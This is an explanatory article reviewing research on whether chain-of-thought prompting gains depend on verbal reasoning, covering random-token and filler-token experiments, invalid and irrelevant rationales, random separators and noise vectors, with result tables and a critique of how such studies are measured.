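# Do language models need verbal reasoning? Random-token demonstrations and chain-of-thought

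## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and what would it mean for the words to be unnecessary?

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get better answers from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The user puts a few problems with worked solutions before the real question, and the model then writes out its own working before it answers. This often raises accuracy a great deal on arithmetic and logic problems. The natural explanation is that the model picks up a way of reasoning from the examples and follows it in words. A more radical idea is that accuracy would still rise if the examples consisted of random tokens, sampled to resemble the text the model learned from. No single study seems to have tested exactly this idea, but researchers have tested several related ones, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

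### How the method works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The number 1854, for instance, may take two tokens, 185 and 4. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one (often simply the most probable), adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product:

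p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next ones. Once it has written a subtotal, it can use that subtotal when generating every later token.

A solved example in the prompt is a demonstration, and a prompt with a handful of them is a few-shot prompt. The demonstrations act only as context, and the model's parameters stay fixed. In direct answering, each demonstration gives only a question and its answer, and the model replies in the same way. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a rationale to each demonstration, which is the reasoning that leads from the question to the answer. Their opening illustration has one demonstration, about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The model must then answer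 a question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more.

| | Demonstration (tennis balls) | Model's output (apples) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 11 | 27, which is wrong |
| Chain-of-thought (CoT) | 5 to start; 2 cans of 3 make 6; 5 + 6 = 11 | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9, which is right |

With eight handwritten demonstrations of this kind, PaLM 540B, then Google's largest language model, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems that mostly take several steps. The effect depended on the model's size and the problems' difficulty. A much smaller Google model, LaMDA 8B, dropped from 3.2% to 1.6%, and Wei and colleagues found that small models tended to write fluent but illogical rationales. On a set of one-step problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without the reasoning.

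### The controls of 2022

The words might still have been incidental, so Wei and colleagues tested three other explanations for why a rationale helps, each with its own variant of the prompt. First, the equation may be the useful part, so the model could write only the equation. Second, the model may benefit merely from producing more tokens before it answers, so a row of dots as long as the equation would be enough. Third, the rationale may only call up relevant knowledge, so it should help just as much when the demonstrations put it after the answer. The scores below are percentages for LaMDA 137B. ASDiv is a collection of word problems that need fewer steps.

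| What the model writes before its answer | GSM8K | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct answering) | 6.5 | 40.1 |
| An equation only | 5.4 | 45.9 |
| Dots only | 6.4 | 39.4 |
| Nothing, with the reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 38.6 |
| Full written reasoning | 14.3 | 46.6 |

On GSM8K, none of the three substitutes beat direct answering. Reordering the demonstrations changed these scores with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, so the gap between them and the chain-of-thought score of 14.3 is not noise.

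The most informative row is the one with the reasoning after the answer. The prompt still contained good worked reasoning, but reading it did not help the model. For LaMDA on these problems, the benefit came from what the model itself wrote before answering.

The equation result is harder to interpret because the equation-only prompt both removes the words and combines several steps into a single expression, so either change could explain the lower score. In one GSM8K problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. Limited to an equation, LaMDA applied the 25% to the minutes instead of the points and answered 6; with full reasoning it reached the correct total of 9. Wei and colleagues concluded that such questions are too hard to turn directly into an equation. On ASDiv, where problems need fewer steps, the equation did almost as well as full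 reasoning. More recent models also seem to depend less on sentences. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, told to reason only in numbers or without proper grammar, stayed about as accurate as when told to be concise and used roughly half the tokens. Llama 3.3 70B did less well with those instructions.

The dots result is also out of date. The dots are filler tokens, which sit between the question and the answer and have no bearing on the problem. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on a set of competition problems from 45% to 51%. The three controls are best read as findings about the models of 2022.

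### Three different claims

Someone who holds that language models do not need verbal reasoning may mean any of the following:

- The demonstrations need not contain reasoning.
- The model need not write reasoning before it answers.
- The model need not compute intermediate steps at all.

Suppose a prompt contains eight blocks of random tokens followed by the cafeteria question, and the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, but the same model gives 27 whenever it has to answer immediately. The demonstrations did not need to contain reasoning, but the model did need to write some, and it worked out an intermediate value, the 3, on the way to its answer. So the claim about demonstrations holds in this case and the other two fail.

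Real experiments have come close to this. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the demonstrations and put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight direct-answer demonstrations brought the same model to only 15.6%, while eight CoT demonstrations brought it to 48.7%. Most of the gain was therefore available without any worked examples. The sentence served as a cue for the model to write out its reasoning, and the procedure relied on that writing. Kojima and colleagues first collected the rationale, then fed it back to the model with a second phrase to draw out the final answer.

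Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, shuffled the words in the demonstrations or replaced every word with "XXX". In most settings, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models barely fell. But every prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, so this too is evidence about demonstrations, not evidence against the model's own written reasoning.

A model can also compute intermediate steps without writing them down. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3, a large model with openly available parameters, small chains of equations and made it answer immediately. It got 31% of them right. When they read the model's internal activations layer by layer, they found the intermediate values of the chain forming in order, with the operands in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. Multi-step computation that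 never appears in the text is called latent reasoning. A model that does well without writing anything may therefore still be working through the steps, so accuracy scores alone cannot show that it needs none.

### Five places for meaningless text

Experiments with nonsense text also differ in where the nonsense goes. There are at least five possibilities.

- It can replace a demonstration. In *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022), models with random tokens in place of their demonstrations still became better few-shot learners. The tasks were labelling and classification, with no chain of thought, and the models received further training on labelled examples.
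- It can replace the instruction, or the separators that mark off questions from answers. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) used random strings as the template around otherwise intact demonstrations.
- It can replace a rationale supplied to the model for the very question it has to answer, so that the model reads scrambled reasoning and only adds the conclusion.
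- It can fill the space before the answer, as the dots did for LaMDA.
- It can go into the training data. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) introduces abstract tokens, unreadable to people, as a reasoning trace that a model learns to use.

A finding about nonsense in one position does not transfer to another, because the nonsense replaces something different each time. Random tokens in a demonstration still let the model write sensible reasoning afterwards, whereas dots before the answer take the place of that reasoning. A scrambled rationale may still contain the numbers that the answer depends on, in which case it is not meaningless for the task. Training also changes the model's parameters, so a string that began as noise can come to carry information. This complicates the labelling and classification result, because those models had a chance to adapt to the task during training, which a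 model that is only prompted does not.

The effect of filler tokens depends on their position. Brauer and colleagues found that filler improved accuracy when it stood between the question and the answer, but had no effect when it stood before the question. A model that doesn't benefit from filler under prompting might still learn to use it through training. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) points out that this doesn't show such models are incapable of using them in principle.

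### How much of the gain survives

Saying that a random prompt works "nearly as well" as CoT is too loose to compare across experiments. A better measure is the recovered share, the part of the gap between direct answering and CoT that some other condition closes:

recovered share = (accuracy in the condition − direct accuracy) ÷ (CoT accuracy − direct accuracy)

If a model scored 20% with direct answering, 60% with CoT and 50% with a prompt of random text, the random text would recover (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 75%, of the gain from CoT. A share of zero means the condition did no better than direct answering, and a negative share means it did worse.

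The share of the chain-of-thought gain recovered by the 2022 controls varied widely. Writing only an equation recovered 89% of LaMDA's gain on ASDiv and −14% on GSM8K. The share also depends on the baseline, so the two should be reported together. On GSM8K, the step-by-step sentence from Kojima and colleagues recovered 76% of the gain when the baseline was eight direct-answer demonstrations, and 79% when it was the bare question.

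It also needs a CoT gain large enough to divide by. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They found large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. GPT-4o's results show the range:

| Dataset | Direct | CoT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 58.8 | 95.8 | 37.0 |
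| PIQA (physical common sense) | 95.5 | 95.9 | 0.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step factual questions) | 85.5 | 84.5 | −1.0 |

A random-token prompt that had no effect on GPT-4o would still score 95.5% on PIQA. A careless report could claim that random tokens match chain-of-thought (CoT) to within half a point, even though the recovered share of CoT's gain would be zero. On StrategyQA, CoT gives no gain over direct answering, so the formula for recovered share breaks down: a prompt that lowered accuracy to 80.5% would get a recovered share of 500%. Only tasks on which CoT clearly beats direct answering can test whether random text has the same effect.

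The direct score can also mislead, sometimes because of how the answer is extracted or scored. Kojima and colleagues tried two phrasings of the prompt that draws out the final answer. On StrategyQA, one phrasing gave text-davinci-002 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it, an apparent gain of 42 points. The other gave 54.3% and 52.3%, a loss of 2 points. Cheng and colleagues traced a similar artefact to widely used GSM8K scoring software, which took the last number in the output as the answer even when the model had put its answer in a box elsewhere. Demonstrations raised scores mostly by teaching the model a format the software could read, which looked like an improvement in reasoning.

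Newer models raise a further difficulty, because many of them reason without prompting. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide says its reasoning models generate an internal chain of thought before they respond. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that asking such models to think step by step brought only marginal benefits and took 20 to 80% more time. If a researcher gives one of these models random tokens and it reasons well, it may have done so without them. For a usable baseline, the researcher has to switch the reasoning off. Brauer and colleagues did this for one model, Kimi K2.5, by inserting an empty reasoning block before its answer. Sprague and colleagues checked how early the answer appeared in each output to make sure that their direct prompts produced direct answers.

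## What happens when the prompt is built from random tokens?

A simple, direct test of the claim would take the eight worked demonstrations that Wei and colleagues used on GSM8K and replace every token with one drawn at random from ordinary text, keeping the length the same. The same model would answer the same questions with the random demonstrations, the real ones, and demonstrations that give only answers. If the random prompt closed most of the gap between direct answering and CoT, the claim would hold for that model and task. A milder version would keep the questions and answers and randomise only the rationales.

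No published study appears to establish either version of the claim. The related experiments did not compare random-token demonstrations with both direct answering and CoT, so the claim that such demonstrations match CoT is still a hypothesis.

In the closest experiment, by Cheng and colleagues, shuffled words or rows of "XXX" in the demonstrations barely lowered the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models. Neither kind of text is made of random tokens, since shuffling keeps every word and number of the original solution, and "XXX" is one string repeated. Cheng and colleagues also found that intact worked demonstrations did not improve these models' reasoning over an instruction to think step by step with no demonstrations. If real demonstrations don't help these models, replacing them with random tokens would not lower accuracy, and the matching scores would not show that random tokens help.

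### The average random string and the best of 160

In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomised a much smaller part of the prompt, the separator between a question and its answer. In a film-review task, for example, they replaced "Answer:" with a string such as "!@#?&" and left the review and its label unchanged. Their released code, *random-prompt*, draws one to five tokens uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary.

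They generated 160 strings for each task, scored each string on 64 labelled examples, and ran the winner on a separate test set. Over nine text classification tasks, the winners beat "Answer:" by about 10% in relative terms. Lu and colleagues also tested a random string that had gone through no such contest. Averaging their results over the seven models in the main comparison gives these accuracies:

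| Separator | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Answer:" | 65.3 |
| A random string, without selection | 60.6 |
| The best of 160 random strings | 71.2 |

The unselected string did worse than "Answer:" on all seven models, so the gain came from the search. The strings it finds also generalize poorly. For GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, the best string on one set of film reviews was "cancell BlakesteamappsGr", which scored 85.9%. On another set with the same two labels, it scored 43.8%, worse than guessing.

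Lu and colleagues then tried the method on GSM8K, using the model Mistral 7B and five demonstrations in each prompt. They compared up to 160 random separators with "Let's think step by step" and repeated the experiment with four different sets of demonstrations.

| Demonstration set | "Let's think step by step" | Average random string | Best random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 46.9 |
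| 2 | 42.2 | 39.3 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| Mean | 38.3 | 37.8 | 47.3 |

The claim that random text beats chain-of-thought by 9 points is weaker than the claim that it matches chain-of-thought. For GSM8K, Lu and colleagues describe selecting and evaluating the strings on a subset of the test data, and the scores for individual prompts are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests the subset had 64 questions. At an accuracy of 38%, the standard error on 64 questions is about 6 points. If all 160 strings were equally good and their errors were independent, luck alone would put the best of them at around 54%. The true figure would be lower because every string was tested on the same questions, so the errors are not independent, but luck could still account for much or all of the 9-point lead.

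The near tie between 38.3 and 37.8 is more interesting because it doesn't depend on selection. Its interpretation depends on whether the five demonstrations contained worked solutions, which Lu and colleagues do not specify. If they did, the prompt would contain five questions, each followed by the separator and some reasoning, and the model would probably write reasoning for the sixth question whatever the separator was. The step-by-step phrase would then be redundant in a prompt with worked demonstrations. If the demonstrations contained only answers, the result would be much more surprising, because random strings would have done about as well as the phrase without any worked examples.

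The scores fit the first reading better. With eight direct-answer demonstrations, the much larger text-davinci-002 scored only 15.6% on GSM8K in experiments by Kojima and colleagues. Mistral 7B is newer, but 38% would still be a high score for answering these problems without any working. It was most likely writing out its reasoning under every separator. A recovered share can't be calculated without a direct-answering score for the same model.

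### Adding noise to an intact prompt

Other researchers kept the question and instructions intact and added noise to them. The models in these experiments write out their solutions with or without the noise, so any gain from the noise is an improvement over written reasoning alone.

In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), researchers in South Korea used random vectors instead of tokens. A language model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers drew random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as all the numbers in that table. They put 10, 15 or 20 of these vectors before or after the prompt. Each vector takes up a position in the input, as a token would, but corresponds to no word or part of a word.

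They tested the vectors on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. The scores with vectors are averages over five random draws.

| Model | Test | No vectors | Vectors before | Vectors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, unfamiliar format | MATH-500 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 48.8 |
| | GSM8K | 37.5 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unfamiliar format | MATH-500 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 69.4 |
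| | GSM8K | 58.3 | 56.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 95.5 | 94.9 | 95.6 |

The 29-point gain from random noise came from a model handicapped by its prompt format. The first two models in the table are base models, which have learned to continue text but not to hold a conversation. The researchers wrapped the questions in a chat template, a set of markers that show where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. This format lowered the base models' accuracy, and the random vectors restored much of it. The two Instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions, gained nothing on GSM8K. A third Instruct model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fell from 85.8% to 76.3% with the vectors in front.

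Some gains occurred without the format problem. On the 30 problems of AIME24, a competition for strong high-school students, adding vectors after the prompt raised the scores of both Qwen Instruct models by 3.3 points, or one problem. On two programming tests, general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved by 2.1 to 6.2 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests changed little.

The work was mainly meant to question soft prompts, which are vectors that researchers train and insert into a model's input to improve its answers. The team replaced the trained vectors of three such methods with random ones, which did about as well. On MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy went from 72.3% to 75.1% for one method, from 74.1% to 73.8% for another and from 72.9% to 73.7% for the third. But the model scored 73.0% with no vectors at all, so on this test the trained vectors provided hardly any gain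 for the random ones to match.

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a long row of slashes instead of random tokens. They inserted it between the system prompt, which holds the general instructions, and the question. All six models they tested improved on MATH-500, by 0.3 to 2.6 points averaged over five runs. On AIME24, the gains were 0.2 to 5.2 points.

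With no slashes, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.9% and 72.3% on MATH-500, a little above the 61.6% and 69.4% they reached with random vectors in the unfamiliar format. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the idea that the vectors mostly undid damage from the template.

The effect of the slashes is fragile. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 72.4% on MATH-500 in this test without them, everything depended on the position:

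| Position of the slashes | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Before the system prompt | 69.6 |
| Between the system prompt and the question | 75.0 |
| At a random point in the input | 51.2 |
| At the end of the input | 0.0 |

When the slashes were placed at the end of the input, the model kept writing slashes. Slashes raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 63.6% to 66.8%, while question marks lowered it to 58.2%, even though Shi and colleagues picked the best length for each symbol. Accuracy dropped sharply when the row of slashes was too long.

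Some of the gains are also small compared with the variation between experiments. Without any inserted tokens, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 35.4%, 41.8% and 43.0% on MATH-500 in different parts of the same paper. Its reported gain in the main comparison was 0.3 points, or one to two problems out of 500.

### How noise could improve an answer

Both groups of researchers looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one. Each earlier token gets a weight, and the weights add up to one, so inserting any token, even a meaningless one, leaves less weight for the others. Both explanations start from this effect but then differ.

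In *From Noise to Diversity*, the share of attention that goes to the random vectors is

w = L ÷ (L + n × eᵍ)

where L is the number of random vectors, n is the number of real tokens so far, and g measures how much more strongly the model attends to a typical real token than to a typical random vector. Take 20 random vectors and 100 real tokens. If the model attends equally to both kinds, then g is 0 and the vectors get 20 ÷ 120, or about 17% of the attention. Once the model has written another 900 tokens, their share is 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 2%. In the experiments g also tended to rise as the model wrote, which would shrink the share further.

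The noise is therefore strongest when the model chooses its first few words and fades as the solution grows. The researchers argue that it pushes the model onto a different opening, after which the model continues as usual. They compared this with raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more probable but keeps their ranking, which the random vectors changed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct still solved 73.3% of MATH-500 with random vectors at the standard temperature of 1, but only 20.8% without them at a temperature of 2.

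If this explanation is right, noise should help most when a model gets several attempts, since each attempt can start differently. The results are consistent with this. With 16 attempts per problem and fresh vectors for each attempt, the model solved 36.7% of AIME24 (11 problems) at least once, compared with 20.0% (6 problems) for ordinary sampling. When all 16 attempts shared one set of vectors, it solved 30.0% (9 problems).

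The team also used the method to collect solutions for further training. The model solved 49.7% of a large set of hard problems at least once in eight attempts with random vectors, compared with 23.8% in eight ordinary attempts. This comparison somewhat favours the vectors, because the researchers chose problems that the model rarely solved without them. Training on the solutions found with random vectors raised the average score on five tests from 40.3% to 43.8%, while training on the ordinary solutions raised it to 42.1%.

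Shi and colleagues give a different explanation for their slashes. Because the inserted tokens are identical, each adds nearly the same small quantity to the result of attention, and the sum pushes in one direction. They write the effect on the original tokens as

new output = λ × old output + a small shift

where λ is slightly below 1 because the original tokens have lost some attention. In the next stage of the model's first layer, this change leaves fewer internal values close to zero. Shi and colleagues found that digits, operators and conjunctions have more near-zero values than other tokens do, so they suggest that the slashes strengthen the parts of a problem that matter for reasoning.

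To test the idea, Shi and colleagues left out the slashes and directly pushed some of the near-zero values away from zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 72.4% to 73.4% on MATH-500, less than the 75.0% it reached with slashes. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 43.0% to 45.8%, slightly more than with slashes. These results support their account, but not decisively, because a general benefit from disturbing the model would produce much the same results. The adjustment adds random amounts to the values, and it also made the models' solutions more varied and raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts. They acknowledge that they do not know why different symbols have different effects.

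Their explanation depends on the inserted tokens being alike, which suggests that random-token demonstrations could lower accuracy. Inserting 55 copies of the word "he" also raised accuracy, but inserting random or unrelated sentences could lower it. They attribute this to the varied tokens shifting the output in many directions at once. A demonstration made of randomly sampled tokens would resemble the random sentence far more than the row of slashes.

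### Where the random tokens come from

"Random tokens from the training distribution" could mean tokens from the general text the model trained on, or tokens from the training set of one task, such as the solved problems in GSM8K. Tokens from GSM8K solutions would include many digits, equals signs and phrases that introduce an answer. Even in random order, these could cue a model to do arithmetic in writing. Tokens from general text would contain far fewer such cues.

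The sampling method also matters. Uniform sampling gives every token the same chance, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, the word "the" appears on average once in 50,000 draws, and the result looks nothing like ordinary writing. Sampling tokens by frequency makes common words common again but leaves them in no sensible order. Sampling from a language model with an empty prompt produces grammatical text that makes sense for short stretches, so its output is the closest of the three to general training text.

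| Source of the material | What it preserves | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw from the vocabulary | The set of possible tokens | Separators (Lu and colleagues) |
| Draw by frequency in general text | How common each token is | In none of the experiments described here |
| Language model with an empty prompt | Frequency, grammar and some coherence | Separators (Lu and colleagues) |
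| Language model given examples of the task | The same, with the task's subject and style | Separators (Lu and colleagues) |
| The demonstration's own words, shuffled | All the words and numbers, without their order | Demonstrations (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Random vectors | The mean and spread of the numbers in the embeddings | Before or after the prompt (*From Noise to Diversity*) |

Drawing by frequency is the most literal reading of the claim, and it is the gap in the table.

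Lu and colleagues are the only ones here who directly compared several ways of generating random strings. When they picked the best of 160 strings, the method made almost no difference. Strings from a language model with an empty prompt were about 0.5% better, in relative terms, than uniformly random ones, and showing the language model some examples of the task added another 0.3%. But searching over so many candidates can hide differences between typical strings. They also counted how often an unselected random string beat "Answer:" on AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic. For Llama 2 7B, 66% of the uniformly random strings beat it, but only 47% of those from the language model with an empty prompt. The uniformly random strings did better on all four models tested this way. So for separators, at least, there is no sign that random strings are useful because they look like training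 text.

The South Korean team used random vectors instead of random tokens because they wanted noise that could push the model in any direction. The embeddings of real tokens vary more in some directions than in others, and random tokens would too. For a fixed total variance, spreading it equally over all directions makes the smallest push in any direction as large as possible, and the team's normal distribution does this. The alternatives they tried scored only slightly lower, within the variation between random draws. But they argue that the noise works because it is unlike anything in the model's training data, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that random tokens help by resembling the training text.

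Text from the task itself can lower accuracy when it is in the wrong place. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) swapped intact rationales between demonstrations, so that each question came with the reasoning for another, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 43.8%. A similar swap in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) also lowered accuracy, but the model still did better than with no demonstrations. The swapped rationales were fluent and on topic, so they were closer to the task's training text than any random sample could be, but this resemblance was not enough to keep the full benefit.

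Other research also supports the idea. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that random labels barely reduce classification accuracy as long as the inputs look like the task's usual text. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports that invalid reasoning gives most of the benefit of valid reasoning if it stays relevant and in order, though sampling tokens at random destroys both properties.

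### What it would take to show a match

A study that claimed random-token demonstrations match CoT would need to rule out several simpler explanations.

- The model may not need demonstrations. The study should include direct answering, ordinary CoT, and a prompt with the same instructions but no demonstrations. The prompt without demonstrations reveals whether the real ones had any effect, which for Cheng and colleagues' models they mostly did not.

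- Length may have an effect of its own. The random demonstrations should contain as many tokens as the real ones. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), researchers had models recite up to eight sonnets or count down from as high as 400 before answering, and accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text grew longer. A long random prompt could fail for the same reason. More tokens could also help, by giving the model more computation, but Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found that filler of the same length recovered none of the benefit of longer reasoning.

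- One random draw may be lucky. The study should use many draws and report their average and spread. It also needs enough questions, and a decision in advance about how small a gap counts as a match. On 64 questions, one answer is worth 1.6 points, so the half-point difference between the step-by-step phrase and the average random string can't establish that the two are equal.

- The researchers may have picked the winner. Any choice of string, length or position should use different questions from the final test. Lu and colleagues did this for classification but apparently not for GSM8K. In *From Noise to Diversity*, the number of vectors in the main results was chosen separately for each model and test, although the team fixed it at 20 when they studied the mechanism.

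- The model may still be reasoning in words. Somebody has to read the outputs to see whether the model wrote out its steps after the random prompt. A random string might also contain a cue by accident. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) investigates whether just one or two fixed tokens at the start of a response can set off reasoning. And if the model's output is itself noise, as when researchers told a model to write random numbers before its answer in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the experiment is testing filler tokens and not demonstrations.

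## Do demonstrations have to be correct or relevant?

A demonstration made of random tokens lacks a correct answer, valid reasoning, a connection to a question and a recognisable layout. Researchers have mostly removed these features one at a time, from demonstrations that people can still read. Models tolerate some of these losses much better than others, and the newest models often do well without any demonstrations.

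### Random labels

The idea that demonstrations can be wrong and still work comes from classification. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* put 16 labelled examples in each prompt, then replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 datasets, scores fell by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement that correct demonstrations bring over none in three of the four set-ups tested. In the fourth, accuracy fell by nearly 10 points.

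So the models were not learning the task from the pairing of texts with labels, and other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in models that predict a label from a text. Removing either the texts or the labels, so that the prompt no longer showed pairs, made the models perform about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse.

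In one experiment close to the random-token idea, the demonstrations paired random sentences with labels chosen at random from the real label set. MetaICL, a small model with extra training in how to use demonstrations, still retained 95% of the gain from proper demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice. The prompts kept only the list of possible labels and the alternation of text and label.

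This isn't enough to draw the same conclusion about chain-of-thought. A classifier chooses from a few words whose meanings it has already learned, so a list of those words is most of what it needs, but there is no such list for a maths solution. The researchers tested only classification and multiple choice. They suspected that correct outputs may also be unnecessary in open-ended writing, but left that to later work.

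### Invalid reasoning and irrelevant reasoning

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* divides each written rationale into two parts. Bridging objects are the things the reasoning has to pass through, which in arithmetic are the numbers and equations. Language templates are the words around them. The researchers then damaged one or both parts by making the steps invalid, putting them in the wrong order, or making them irrelevant to the question.

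In one of the eight demonstrations, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. The correct rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The irrelevant one is instead a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair, with different numbers. The scores are for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K questions.

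| Rationales in the demonstrations | Accuracy (%) | Recovered share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct answering) | 15.4 | 0 |
| Intact | 48.5 | 100 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 73 |
| Numbers in the wrong order | 35.8 | 62 |
| Words from another problem | 32.8 | 53 |
| Numbers from elsewhere | 27.5 | 37 |
| Words in the wrong order | 25.8 | 31 |
| Numbers and words in the wrong order | 23.1 | 23 |
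| Numbers and words from elsewhere | 11.0 | −13 |

Invalid reasoning recovers about 73% of the improvement from chain-of-thought. The model scores 15.4% without any reasoning, 39.5% with invalid reasoning and 48.5% with valid reasoning. This work is usually summarized as showing that invalid reasoning keeps 80 to 90% of chain-of-thought's performance, but that figure divides one score by the other (39.5 is 81% of 48.5) without subtracting what the model scores with no reasoning.

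The step-by-step sentence from Kojima and colleagues, with no demonstrations, already brought text-davinci-002 to 40.7%. Eight invalid demonstrations did no better, though the scores come from separate experiments, so a difference of a point or so means little. Valid demonstrations reached 48.5%. They added about 8 points to the score from the sentence alone, while invalid ones seem to have added nothing. Validity hardly mattered for getting the model to reason in writing, which a single sentence could also do, but it is a little misleading to say that it hardly mattered overall.

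The model's output helps explain why irrelevance did so much more damage. After invalid demonstrations, the model wrote rationales that looked just like those it wrote after valid demonstrations, and when it got the right answer, the steps were almost always sound. After irrelevant demonstrations, 15 of the 20 rationales that the researchers read were about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers on buses. When the words of the demonstrations were out of order, 14 of 20 rationales were out of order too. The model copied irrelevance and disorder but not bad logic, perhaps because irrelevance shows in names and numbers that don't match the question, while a model has to follow the argument to notice an invalid step.

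This affects how one would build a random-token prompt. If only the rationales are random, every demonstration shows a question followed by unrelated tokens, and a model that copies this pattern will write noise. Randomising the questions as well removes the pattern, so it might do less harm even though it makes more of the prompt random.

The researchers ran the same tests on three other models. PaLM is a Google model. Flan-PaLM is PaLM further trained to follow instructions, using data that included worked solutions to arithmetic problems. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 is a successor to text-davinci-002.

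| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Direct | Intact rationales | Invalid | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 16.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 16.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

For Flan-PaLM, rationales about the wrong problem recovered the whole gain. This is about the strongest evidence, among experiments with a proper direct-answering baseline, that the content of demonstrations can be irrelevant. But the demonstrations were still fluent English with correct arithmetic, and each ended by stating an answer in the usual form. Flan-PaLM had also already been trained on the skill that the test measured, so it could write out solutions and apparently needed the prompt only as a cue to do so.

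### Why some errors do more damage than others

*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) tests similar changes on a wider range of tasks, mainly with a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. In its sports task, the model must classify a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" as plausible or implausible. The worked rationale lists the player's sport, then the sport the action belongs to. The sentence is plausible if the two match.

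| Change to the demonstrations | GSM8K (%) | Sports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 10.1 | 71.1 |
| Intact rationales | 27.4 | 93.7 |
| Placeholders instead of numbers or activities | 25.7 | 92.1 |
| Wrong equations or wrong sports | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| Words in an unusual order | 23.2 | 68.3 |
| People and things that don't match the question | 16.6 | 69.2 |

On GSM8K, demonstrations with errors like 5 + 3 = 7 lowered the model's accuracy by only 3 points. On the sports task, demonstrations with wrong facts lowered it to slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The arithmetic errors probably did less harm because a model that can add will still add correctly after reading a wrong sum. But the sports task depends entirely on comparing two sports, so a rationale that calls a basketball move part of soccer while keeping the original verdict probably teaches the model that the comparison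 doesn't decide the answer.

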